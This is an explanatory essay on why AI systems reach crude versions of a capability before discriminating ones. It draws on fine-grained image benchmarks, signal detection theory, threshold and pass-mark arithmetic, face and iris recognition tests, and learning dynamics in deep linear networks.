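# Why the crude version of an AI capability arrives before the discriminating one

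## What are the crude and the discriminating versions of a capability?

AI systems often seem to learn a task in broad terms well before they can make fine distinctions within it. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed photographs of birds to InternVL3, an open model that answers questions about images. It picked the right class of animal (bird rather than insect, say) 99.76% of the time, but the right species only 61.18% of the time when it had to choose among species in the same genus, such as the black-footed albatross and the Laysan albatross.

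A crude capability is the ability to do a task in broad terms, such as telling a bird from an insect or flagging objects that might be guns. A discriminating capability is the ability to separate cases that look alike but call for different treatment. The gap between them can be a difference in performance, which is about 39 percentage points for InternVL3 on birds, or the time between a system managing the crude version and managing the discriminating one.

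In that definition, whether cases "call for different treatment" depends on the job. An airport that wants birds off its runway doesn't need to know which species of albatross is there, so InternVL3 discriminates well enough for that job. The same model is close to useless for a survey of one albatross species. A system is therefore crude only relative to a job, and there is no sharp line between crude and discriminating. InternVL3 scored 90.75% on questions of intermediate difficulty, such as whether a bird is an albatross or a gull.

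Researchers in image recognition distinguish coarse labels (bird) from fine labels (Laysan albatross), but discriminating capability involves more than knowing the fine labels. A gun detector may have only one label, "gun", and still have difficulty telling a gun from an umbrella or a phone that resembles one in bad light. A harmless case that closely resembles a true one is called a hard negative. For a filter on dangerous text, a question about how to kill a stuck computer process is a hard negative. Tests differ a great deal in how many hard negatives they contain, and a test without any measures crude capability, whatever its title. Yu and colleagues drew their wrong answers from the same parent category as the right one, so that a model could not score well by rejecting absurd options.

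### Three meanings of "before"

The claim that the crude version comes before the discriminating one could be about a single model's training, successive generations of models, or the tools people use.

During training, a neural network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over a very large body of examples. Researchers can save copies along the way and test each one. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for language models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, using 91 small tasks that ranged from copying a word to chaining several operations. They recorded when each model first passed 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

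That agreement depends on what counts as having learned a task. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues used a set share of each model's own best score as the threshold. They suspect that a weak model can get close to its own low best score very early, without being able to do the task in any useful sense. So a claim about order needs a fixed score as the threshold, preferably one that a user would care about. The tasks in their study also run from simple to compound, which is not quite the same as from coarse to fine. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) deals with broad and narrow categories directly, and it allows for an exception where the narrow categories are very different from one another.

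The order in which capabilities appear across generations of models is distinct from the order in which a single model learns them during training, but some evidence links the two. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) followed saved copies of the OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and concluded that models of different sizes learn the same things in the same order. Early in training, all of them came to rate grammatical but nonsensical text as more probable. The smallest stayed at that stage, while larger ones went on to rate such text as less probable. Fluency looks like the crude capability here, and telling sensible sentences from merely fluent ones looks like the discriminating one.

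The OPT models were all trained on the same data and split text into tokens the same way. That made them good subjects for the experiment, but it also means the result may not carry over to commercial models, whose makers often change the data, design and training method between releases.

Yu and colleagues list a specialist recogniser, published in 2022, that scored 93.10% on the collection of bird photographs they used to test InternVL3, a model from 2025. The two scores come from different tests, but a system that constantly confused close relatives would struggle to reach 93% across 200 species. Fine discrimination among birds therefore probably existed years before InternVL3 failed at it. If the crude version does come first across generations, it does so only within one line of systems.

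An institution can keep using a crude tool long after better methods exist. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the building of applications and from their adoption, and argues that the three happen on different timescales. An earlier list by the same researchers covers about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of them ran on statistical techniques that are decades old.

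An institution can also install a tool before anyone knows how well it discriminates. The essay gives the example of a program from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its apparent accuracy in validation came partly from flagging patients whom doctors were already treating.

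Evidence about one of these orders is not evidence about the others. A training curve doesn't show which tool a hospital will buy, and a hospital's bad experience with a tool doesn't show the order in which the underlying model learned things. In the sepsis case, for example, a faulty input caused the trouble.

### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Many detection systems produce a score, and raise an alarm or act when it exceeds a threshold that somebody has picked. The standard vocabulary for the resulting errors comes from medicine. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a test for prostate cancer, which divides the level of a protein in the blood by the volume of the prostate. All 2,162 men in the example also had a biopsy, and the paper treats the biopsy result as the truth. The middle row below holds the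 published counts. The other two rows are approximate because they are reconstructed from published percentages.

| Threshold (ng/mL/cc) | Cancer, flagged | Cancer, missed | No cancer, flagged | No cancer, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 497 | 2 | 1,613 | 50 |
| 0.08 | 489 | 10 | 1,400 | 263 |
| 0.15 | 359 | 140 | 715 | 948 |

Four terms describe the middle row:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags: 489 of 499, or 98%.
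- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 263 of 1,663, or 16%.
- The base rate is how common true cases are among everyone examined: 499 of 2,162, or 23%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true: 489 of 1,889, or 26%.

Before the test, a man in this group had a 23% chance of significant cancer, and after a positive result he had a 26% chance. A positive result therefore barely changed his estimated risk, even though the test had 98% sensitivity. A negative result was more informative, since 96% of the men it cleared were free of significant cancer. High sensitivity is easy to achieve, because a system that flags everything scores 100%. Positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 2,162 men had cancer, about 0.5% of the same test's positive results would be correct.

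Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other without improving the test itself. Raising it from 0.08 to 0.15 spares about 685 men a false alarm but misses about 130 more cancers.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates discrimination from the threshold. As Cacioli (2026) describes it in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, each case supplies some amount of evidence, and the values for harmless cases and true cases form two overlapping spreads. The distance between their centres, in units of their width, measures discrimination and is usually written d′. The threshold is a point on the same scale and is mathematically independent of d′.

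The prostate percentages give a d′ of roughly 0.8, 1.05 and 0.8 at the three thresholds, so the test is about equally weak at each. With a better test that had a d′ of 3 and bell-shaped spreads of equal width, doctors could choose a threshold that missed 5 cancers instead of 10 and raised about 420 false alarms instead of 1,400. Changing the threshold on the old test can't reduce both numbers at once.

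Language models show the same split when they refuse requests. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same set of unsafe and safe requests under different system prompts, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. Some of the safe requests looked sensitive. A refusal counted as an alarm. Every model was more ready to refuse when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The prompts had a much smaller effect on d′, and its direction varied from model to model. The choice of model had a very large effect on d′.

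For a model with a d′ of 2.4, near the reported averages, moving the threshold from the average under "answer" prompts to the average under "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Adding stern instructions therefore mostly increases refusals of both kinds. The evidence is stronger for open models than for the strongest commercial ones, because this part of the study tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

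A setting that seems to control only the threshold may also change discrimination, so it isn't safe to assume its effect. Cacioli tested whether temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, would shift only the threshold. In three small models, it changed both the threshold and discrimination. The measured separation between right and wrong answers rose with temperature, even as the models got more questions wrong. Similarly, when a vendor announces fewer false alarms, a buyer who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell whether the product discriminates better or just has a higher threshold.

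### Distance between cases

The same system can do very well on one pair of cases and very badly on another. The simplest model of why this happens puts every case on a single scale, such as how urgently a patient needs care. Two cases lie a distance D apart, and the system estimates each one's position with a random error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s.

The system ranks the pair correctly whenever the reading for the higher case comes out above the reading for the lower one. On average the two readings differ by D. Each contributes its own error, and the variances of independent errors add up (s² + s² = 2s²), so the difference has a standard deviation of s√2. The probability of a correct ranking is then

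P(correct) = Φ(D / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. When D is zero the result is 0.5, a coin toss.

Two examples:

- **Far pair, D = 4s.** 4 / 1.414 = 2.83, and Φ(2.83) is about 0.998. The system gets the order wrong roughly once in 430 tries.
- **Near pair, D = 0.4s.** 0.4 / 1.414 = 0.28, and Φ(0.28) is about 0.61. The system gets the order wrong nearly two times in five.

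These distances were chosen to give results close to InternVL3's bird scores, so the match is not evidence for the model. Naming a species is also a different task from ranking a pair. The example shows only that one system with one level of noise can produce both numbers. Because the result depends on the ratio of D to s, the noise would have to fall to a tenth of its current size for the system to rank the near pair as reliably as it now ranks the far one.

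The formula is about a century old. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone derived scales for things like the quality of handwriting from people's choices between two specimens. In the simplest of his five cases, the distance between two specimens is 1.4142 times a figure calculated from how often judges prefer one to the other. This is the formula above solved for D.

Thurstone stated that case's assumptions openly. One is that the errors on the two specimens are unrelated. But a judge in a generous mood may overrate both, and because the shared error cancels out, the pair is easier to rank than the formula predicts. Another is that the noise is equal for every specimen, but Cacioli found unequal spreads in every condition of the language-model experiment.

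The single scale is probably the biggest simplification for AI systems. Two albatrosses differ in several features, and a model may not detect the one that matters. D is then effectively zero for that model, and reducing noise won't help until the model learns to use that feature.

### What the evidence has to settle

To test fairly whether the crude version arrives first, we need to try the same line of systems on both the crude and the discriminating task, with a fixed bar for success and hard negatives in the test. We also need to consider whether systems simply pass easy tests before hard ones, in which case the order would be mostly a fact about the tests rather than about AI.

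If something more is going on, the cause could be the way networks learn, a shortage of borderline training examples, or the thresholds that developers choose, and each would call for a different remedy. How long does the gap last, and does it close at all where true cases are rare or experts disagree? The answers affect which actions an organisation can hand to a system that has only the crude capability, and which should wait.

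## How much of the order follows from logic alone?

Part of the order is arithmetic. Suppose a system sorts photographs into four kinds of seabird: black-footed albatross, Laysan albatross, herring gull and western gull. The same system can tell albatrosses from gulls without further training if we read either albatross answer as "albatross" and either gull answer as "gull". Every answer that had the right species still has the right group, and any answer that mistook one albatross for the other becomes right. The two-group answers are therefore right at least as often as the four-species answers.

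In symbols, let f(x) be the fine label that the system gives to case x, let y be the true fine label, and let g be the rule that assigns each fine label to its group. If f(x) = y, then g(f(x)) = g(y). It follows that

coarse accuracy = fine accuracy + share of cases with a wrong label from the right group

The last term can't be negative, so when a system first reaches any given threshold for species, such as 90%, the merged version has already reached it for groups or does so that same day. The coarse version therefore arrives either before the fine one or at the same time.

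Here is an example with invented numbers, using 100 photographs of each species:

| True species | Right species | Wrong species, right group | Wrong group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Laysan albatross | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| Herring gull | 58 | 32 | 10 |
| Western gull | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All 400 | 240 | 120 | 40 |

The system names the species correctly 60% of the time and the group 90% of the time. If the threshold is 80%, the coarse capability has arrived and the fine one hasn't. But if all 160 errors had crossed between albatrosses and gulls, both scores would be 60% and there would be no gap. Logic guarantees that the group score can't be lower than the species score, but the size of the gap depends on which mistakes the system makes. The gap also can't exceed the species error rate, so a system with 99% species accuracy has a gap of at most one percentage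 point.

The proof holds only if both scores are plain accuracy on the same test cases. Many benchmarks instead average the scores of their categories, which can reverse the order. For example, a test might cover nine species of gull and one of albatross. A system that names every gull correctly but calls every albatross a gull would average 90% over the ten species but 50% over the two groups. The proof also assumes that the group answers come from merging the species answers. A language model asked two separate questions might call a bird a gull when asked for its group and a Laysan albatross when asked for its species.

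The proof leaves open most of what a buyer would want to know. It doesn't show how long the gap will last, since it holds equally for a day and for thirty years. It doesn't show whether the 120 within-group errors matter, which depends on whether the buyer runs an airport or a survey of albatrosses. It also doesn't explain why developers release systems, and institutions buy them, while the gap is still wide.

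### Tasks that do not nest

Merging requires a rule that turns every fine answer into a coarse one. A detector that sorts objects into guns, gun-shaped objects and everything else can merge the first two labels, so the proof covers it. The proof does not cover producing and judging text, because no rule turns a model's own essay into a verdict on somebody else's.

A model that can produce the right answer to a sum can judge another answer by comparing the two, but this doesn't work when many different answers are good, as with essays. Using a reliable judge to produce good answers works more generally. If a model writes an acceptable answer once in 1,000 attempts, a developer can keep drawing attempts until the judge accepts one, which takes 1,000 attempts on average. Logic therefore gives no reason to expect production to come before judgement, and models are sometimes better at judging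 answers than producing them. The claims that judging lags and that persuasion comes before accuracy each need their own evidence.

### Selecting the failures

Epic's sepsis alarm is well known because it failed in hospitals. A list of well-known AI disappointments will contain many systems that managed the broad task but not the fine one, whatever the true proportion is. Suppose the crude task came first in exactly half of all non-nested pairs, so that there was no pattern. Someone who examined 40 pairs and wrote up only the 20 that fitted would still have an impressive collection of examples.

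Such collections are easy to assemble because AI's abilities are uneven. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick recounts that he and his co-authors coined the term "jagged frontier" in 2023 to describe how AI does some work very well and other work very badly, in ways that don't match people's sense of what is difficult. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* describes a study of highly skilled workers in which AI improved performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities. On tasks outside them, performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points.

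*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. Each of a model's task scores is expressed in standard deviations above or below the human average, and extreme values are capped (at 3, for example). The standard deviation of the results is the jaggedness index. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 on contest mathematics, measured against expert humans, and −1.02 on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47, for an index of 0.91. With only two tasks, the index is half the difference between the scores, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers as an illustration of the method.

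Jaggedness means that abilities are uneven, with no particular direction, whereas the claim that crude capabilities arrive before discriminating ones needs a direction. Contest mathematics, for example, isn't a cruder version of visual puzzles. A skeptic could therefore accept the literature on jaggedness and still doubt the claim. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner argues that AI abilities will stay extremely uneven. Morris and colleagues also think this likely, though they allow that it may be a passing stage on the way to general intelligence. Either way, there will be enough failures that someone could pick examples to fit the claim.

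Researchers can answer this objection by choosing the pairs of tasks before seeing any results and counting the pairs in which the discriminating version came first. The objection applies less to Yu and colleagues' bird questions than to a list of scandals, because the questions tested the same model at coarse, intermediate and fine levels.

### Where the pass mark sits

A capability can also seem to arrive late because of how people score it. Suppose a task takes ten steps, every step must be right, and errors on different steps are independent. The chance of success is then the chance per step multiplied by itself ten times:

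| Success per step | Ten steps in a row |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose the pass mark is 90% for both the single step and the whole ten-step task. The single step passes when its error rate falls to 10%, and the task passes when the error rate per step falls to about 1.05%. If the error rate halves every year, the task passes more than three years after the single step. Errors that cluster in the same difficult cases would shorten the delay. If a fine label takes more steps to reach than a coarse one, some of the lag between them will come from this arithmetic.

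This argument has come up before in research on language models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities of large models that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. According to Morris and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the apparent jumps in ability were artefacts of non-linear scores, which don't rise in proportion to the underlying skill. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a ten-digit answer. The chance of getting all ten digits right seems to jump, while the number of correct digits rises gradually.

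A later essay, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, accepts that the underlying skill grows smoothly but argues that the sudden arrival is still real for people, because they care about whether a system can do a job. One of its examples is chess, where engines improved by about 50 Elo points (the standard chess rating) a year for 40 years, yet grandmasters went from winning 90% of games against them in 2000 to losing 90% ten years later.

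Those figures are slightly inconsistent. In the Elo system, an expected score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 760 points, or 15 years at 50 points a year. The general point still holds, because 15 years is short compared with 40.

I don't think the pass-mark effect makes the gap an illusion. If a job needs ten correct steps in a row, a system that scores 35% can't do it. But the effect makes arrival dates unreliable evidence about discrimination. A fair comparison would give the crude and discriminating tests the same number of steps and report a smooth score alongside the pass rate.

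The number of answer options can also create a misleading gap. Random guessing gets 50% on two groups and 25% on four species, so a system that knows nothing about birds shows a gap of 25 points. The usual correction subtracts the chance score, then divides by the difference between a perfect score and the chance score. In the seabird example, the species score becomes (60 − 25) / 75 = 47% and the group score becomes (90 − 50) / 50 = 80%, so the gap remains. But for a system that scores 70% on species and 80% on groups, the gap disappears, because both scores become 60%.

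Offering two options every time avoids the problem. In the model of distance between cases, the far and near pairs were both choices between two options, and the near pair was still much harder. A gap in difficulty can therefore appear without extra options, although they can exaggerate it.

### Faces and irises

Some narrow systems made extremely fine distinctions years before general ones could. The clearest case is face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests it continuously. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a summary by Neurotechnology, which takes part in the tests, gives the results as of October 19, 2026. One test compares visa photographs with photographs from border crossings, at a threshold that accepts one pair of strangers in a million. The best system failed to match photographs of the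 same person 0.14% of the time, and the median system 0.78%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best result corresponds to a d′ of about 7.7, compared with about 1 for the prostate test.

Most of this progress happened years ago. NIST found that software for searching face databases became 20 times better between 2014 and 2018. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score that nearly half of all pairs of strangers would reach, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one such pair in two million would reach. By March 2023, two years before InternVL3 was mixing up albatrosses, the best miss rate on the visa and border comparison was already 0.16%, according to Neurotechnology.

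Accuracy depends heavily on the conditions. At unattended kiosks, where faces are often tilted or partly outside the picture, the best system missed 3.34% of true matches and the median system 13.17%, even at a looser threshold that wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy as much lower for surveillance images of people who aren't cooperating.

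Random strangers are also fairly easy negatives compared with twins. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, tested algorithms on 5,938 images from 698 pairs of twins. With the threshold set to accept one pair of strangers in 10,000 as the same person, five of the most accurate algorithms accepted more than 99% of identical-twin pairs and 78% to 85% of same-sex fraternal pairs.

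Algorithms improved on ordinary faces but not at telling same-sex twins apart. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that skin texture could separate them, but many networks first shrink or compress the photograph, which removes that detail and may explain the lack of progress. Grother still listed twins as a caveat in June 2026, and noted that people may do better than algorithms on them when the images are good enough.

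Iris recognition is a second case. In NIST's *IREX 10*, systems search for a person among 500,000 enrolled people, with the threshold set so that 1% of searches for someone who isn't enrolled produce a false candidate. If the comparisons are independent, that allows about one false match in 50 million comparisons. In an earlier analysis of different images, NIST traced the failures of the most accurate systems almost entirely to poorly presented irises. Some of the *IREX 10* images date from before 2014, so organisations were collecting iris images for practical use by then.

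AI as a whole doesn't master broad tasks first and fine ones later. A face matcher can make the fine distinctions needed to separate a million strangers, but it can't tell an umbrella from a gun. The order may still hold within a single line of systems. Face matchers learned to tell strangers apart first, and they still can't reliably tell twins apart.

### What would count against the pattern

On nested tasks, plain accuracy can never show the fine version arriving first, so finding the coarse version ahead is not evidence of anything beyond what the proof establishes. A better test is how often the errors fall within the right group. With two groups of two species, a system that picks its wrong answers at random will land in the right group one time in three. In the seabird example, 120 of the 160 errors (75%) did. If real systems stayed near one third across tasks that researchers had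 chosen in advance, the gap in accuracy between the two versions would come from merging the labels, not from any special difficulty with similar cases.

When a model can pass the discriminating task without being able to pass the crude one, the order in which models pass them can count as evidence. If researchers chose pairs of such tasks in advance and tested them fairly, and models passed the discriminating task first about as often as the crude one, the claim that the crude version arrives first would be wrong.

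## Why do neural networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones?

Merging species labels into groups guarantees that a system's group score can't be lower than its species score, but it doesn't explain why a network's mistakes are concentrated among close relatives, or why this happens early in training. The best-developed explanation is that broad distinctions account for more of the variation in the training data, and that networks with more than one layer learn the largest sources of variation first.

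### A network simple enough to solve

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli work this out for a deep linear network, which is about the simplest network with more than one layer. It takes in the identity of an item, such as a canary, and predicts the item's properties, such as whether it flies. The input x passes through one table of weights, W₁, and the result passes through a second, W₂:

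prediction = W₂W₁x

After each example, training shifts every weight slightly in the direction that most reduces the squared error. The network only multiplies, so a single table could compute anything the two tables can. But the two tables learn differently from a single one, which is why the network learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

Here is a small set of data in the form that their simulation uses:

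| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits such a table into components, each of which links a pattern across the items to a pattern across the properties. One component contrasts the canary and the salmon with the oak and the rose, and links that contrast mainly to moving and having roots. Each component has a strength, called its singular value s. The original table is the sum of the components, each multiplied by its strength.

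For a regular tree like this one, counting shared properties is enough to find the singular values. Every item has three properties. The canary and the salmon share two of them, as do the oak and the rose, while an animal and a plant share only one. To get s² for a split, take one item, add up what it shares with its own side (including itself), and subtract what it shares with the other side:

- Animals against plants: (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, so s = 1.73.
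- Canary against salmon: 3 − 2 = 1, so s = 1. Oak against rose gives the same result.

One more component represents what all four items have in common, with s² = 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 and s = 2.65.

### How each component grows

Let a be the strength with which the network currently reproduces a component. It starts near zero and has to reach s. If the initial weights are small and training is gradual, the components grow almost independently, and each follows

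τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the size of the training steps and the number of examples. The factor (s − a) is the error that remains. The factor a comes from having two layers. A weight in one layer affects the prediction only through the other layer, so while both are small, changing either makes little difference and the training signal is weak. Each component therefore stays near zero for a long time, rises quickly and then levels off. Getting from a tiny starting strength ε to within ε of s takes about

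t = (τ / s) ln(s / ε)

The logarithm changes slowly, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

With a starting strength of 0.0001, the network is halfway to learning the animal–plant component at 2.8τ and the canary–salmon component at 4.6τ. The next table shows each component's progress at three times and the network's prediction for "flies", where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Time | Common to all | Animal–plant | Canary–salmon | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Oak flies |
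|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2τ | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3.5τ | 100% | 91% | 10% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| 6τ | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

At 3.5τ the network has learned that some animals fly and plants don't, but it can barely tell which animal does. Its prediction of whether the salmon flies is also worse than its initial near-zero prediction. The total error falls throughout training, but the fastest way to reduce it is to get the animals roughly right as a group and correct the salmon later. Saxe and colleagues compare this kind of mistake to young children's belief that worms have bones.

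A network with a single table of weights doesn't learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Its components grow at a rate of (s − a)/τ, without the extra factor a, so they all reach the halfway point at 0.69τ. The order therefore requires both depth and data with a tree-like structure. In larger trees where every group splits into many, the time to learn a level rises with the square root of the number of categories at that level. Other things being equal, a level with 400 categories would take ten times as long to learn as a level with four.

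The theory simplifies the inputs by treating each item as a separate signal, so the canary's input is no more like the salmon's than like the oak's. In photographs, close relatives also look alike, which probably makes them even harder to tell apart. The solution also assumes that the network starts with almost no knowledge, so it doesn't describe adapting an already trained model to a new task. However, an earlier simulation of a more realistic, non-linear network followed the same sequence, separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items.

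### When the fine distinction comes first

The order can also reverse. Suppose we describe the four items by eight yes-or-no properties and write +1 for yes and −1 for no. The similarity of two items is then the number of properties on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. Let every animal agree with every plant on four properties and disagree on four, for a similarity of 0. Let the canary and the salmon be near-opposites that agree on only two of the eight, for a similarity of −4, and let the oak and the rose be just as different. The same rule now gives:

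- Animals against plants: (8 − 4) − (0 + 0) = 4, so s = 2.
- Canary against salmon: 8 − (−4) = 12, so s = 3.46.

This network gets halfway to separating the canary from the salmon at 1.5τ, and animals from plants at 2.5τ. That doesn't contradict the merging proof, which is about accuracy on nested labels rather than the strength of each component.

If the groups at a middle level of a hierarchy are very unlike one another, that level can have the largest singular values. Saxe and colleagues use this reversal to explain why people are quicker to name something as a bird than as an animal or a robin.

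The exception probably doesn't help much with hard negatives, because high similarity means a small singular value and slow learning. But it shows that narrow categories aren't always hard to learn. A network might learn to tell a penguin from a hummingbird before it learns the properties that all birds share.

### Fine features that never arrive

In the examples so far, the fine distinction arrives late but does arrive. With noisy data it may not. Saxe and colleagues consider a category hidden in a large table of random objects and features. Its features occur with probability p in its members and with a lower probability q everywhere else. Whether the network finds the category depends on a quantity they call coherence:

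coherence = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × (members × category features) / √(all objects × all features)

If the coherence is 1 or less, the network doesn't learn the category. For example, with 1,000 objects, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category with 40 members and 40 features then has a coherence of 1,600 / 1,265 = 1.26, so the network can learn it at least partly. With 20 members and the same 40 features, the coherence is only 0.63, so the network doesn't learn it. The result strictly holds only for very large tables, but it suggests that a network may never learn some small categories, rather than just learning them late.

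The labels can have a similar effect. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) considers a network that learns to sort images into two broad classes, such as cats and dogs, each with k subclasses, such as breeds. An ordinary image contains some patches with a feature common to the whole class (the shape of the ears, say), some with a feature of its subclass, and many with only noise. A hard image lacks the common feature, as in a close-up of fur, and contains faint traces of the other class.

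Suppose a network is trained on images labelled only "cat" or "dog", and there are k breeds of cat. Every ordinary cat image contains the feature common to all cats, but only about one in k contains the feature of a particular breed. The parts of the network that detect the common feature therefore grow about k times as fast as those that detect a breed's feature. Once they are strong enough to classify the training images correctly, little error remains and learning almost stops. The network then responds to a breed's own feature about 1/k as strongly as to the common one, or about a hundredth as strongly if there are 100 breeds.

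Such a network makes very few mistakes on ordinary images, but its error rate on hard ones is substantial. Hong and colleagues prove that this error rate remains substantial after any practical amount of further training.

Labelling the same images by breed removes the effect. Within a single breed, the common feature and the breed's own feature occur about equally often, so the network's detectors for the two features grow at a similar speed. The network can then tell cats from dogs well in both ordinary and hard images. Fine labels can therefore improve the broad capability when the obvious cue is missing. This is relevant to any detector whose developer has only yes-or-no labels.

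The proof rests on strong assumptions. The network has two layers, the features are unrelated to one another, the labels contain no errors, and the number of subclasses is neither too small nor too large. The training set also contains no hard images, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge exaggerates the bias. A developer who includes hard images might do better than the theory predicts, though they warn that a network could overfit a limited training set before it learns the rarer features.

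Their experiments support a moderate version of the claim. They trained networks on photographs of living things with labels of varying fineness, then retrained and tested them on 11 broad groups. Errors on the broad groups fell as the number of training labels rose towards 1,000, then increased again. Giving every photograph its own label worked badly, presumably because the network had to rely on trivial differences between images. Random labels worked worst, so the benefit comes from labels that follow real differences, not from having more labels.

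### From simple statistics to compound skills

Networks that nobody can solve exactly learn in a similar order. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Refinetti and colleagues found in 2023 that networks first learn how the averages of the classes differ, then how features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. A network that sorts gulls from albatrosses might first use average brightness, and only later use how a dark wing tends to go with a pale head. Belrose and colleagues extended the finding to real data in 2024.

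Language models go through comparable stages. According to Biderman and colleagues, their predictions very early in training follow how common each word is, soon afterwards which pairs of words tend to occur in sequence, and then sequences of three words. The stages look much the same in models of different sizes and designs.

Liu and colleagues propose the implicit curriculum hypothesis, that models acquire skills in a stable order and learn compound skills after their parts. Across 91 tasks, the order in which models acquired skills had an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models, with a range of 0.64 to 0.93. The models had quite different training data, and one was oriented towards code. (The researchers report nine models in the text, but their correlation table lists ten.) Models learned early to copy and to work out whom a pronoun refers to in simple sentences. They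 then learned to change letters to capitals, form plurals and translate words, roughly in that order, and learned most of the compound tasks last.

When the threshold was 80% of each model's own best score instead of a fixed value, the average correlation across 36 pairs of models fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08.

To test whether compound skills follow their parts, Liu and colleagues chained simple tasks together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the compound task arrived no earlier than its parts. Some of this is again an effect of using a pass mark, because a compound task requires every step to be right and so tends to reach the mark later.

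The exceptions are harder to explain that way. In 19 cases the compound task came before one of its parts, and in three it came before both. All three involve picking out a first letter. In the published example of the stand-alone task, the input is a whole sentence, while the compound versions start from a single word, so the stand-alone task may have been harder.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, come closer to testing broad categories against narrow ones. They followed GPT-2 small, an early language model, through 400,000 training steps, comparing verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "flee". Both kinds can come before "to the", but the next word is likely to be a recipient ("family") after a verb of giving and a place ("airport") after a verb of motion. At each saved step, the researchers measured how much the model's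 predictions for the next word differed between verbs.

The model began to separate the two classes of verb 50 steps before it began to separate verbs within either class. For a second pair of classes, verbs like "meet" and verbs like "spray", both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Differences within a class never appeared first. The 50-step lead was tiny, but the difference between classes peaked within the first 3,000 steps, whereas differences within a class kept growing until the end of training. The evidence that the broad distinction finished developing early is therefore clearer than the evidence that it started early. These results come from one model, although Jian and Manning confirmed the pattern in three training runs.

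### Simple, or just frequent?

Biderman and colleagues also raise a rival explanation. Networks may first learn whatever occurs unusually often in the training data, and simple patterns may just happen to be common. They don't test this, and it is difficult to test with nested categories because a broad category always contains at least as many examples as any category inside it. If frequency is the cause, developers should be able to narrow the gap by collecting more borderline cases. Extra examples will help less if networks learn simple patterns first even when complex ones are equally common.

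In the cat and dog result, breed features stay weak because each is k times rarer than the common feature. Relabelling helps because it makes a breed feature as frequent as the common feature within a class. The images stay the same, so the result depends on how often a feature occurs among the examples that share a label.

The canary and salmon examples, however, show that at least in the linear network, counting examples of each category isn't enough to predict what the network learns first. In both versions, all four items are equally frequent and each broad group has two members. Only the similarities between items differ, yet the order of learning reverses.

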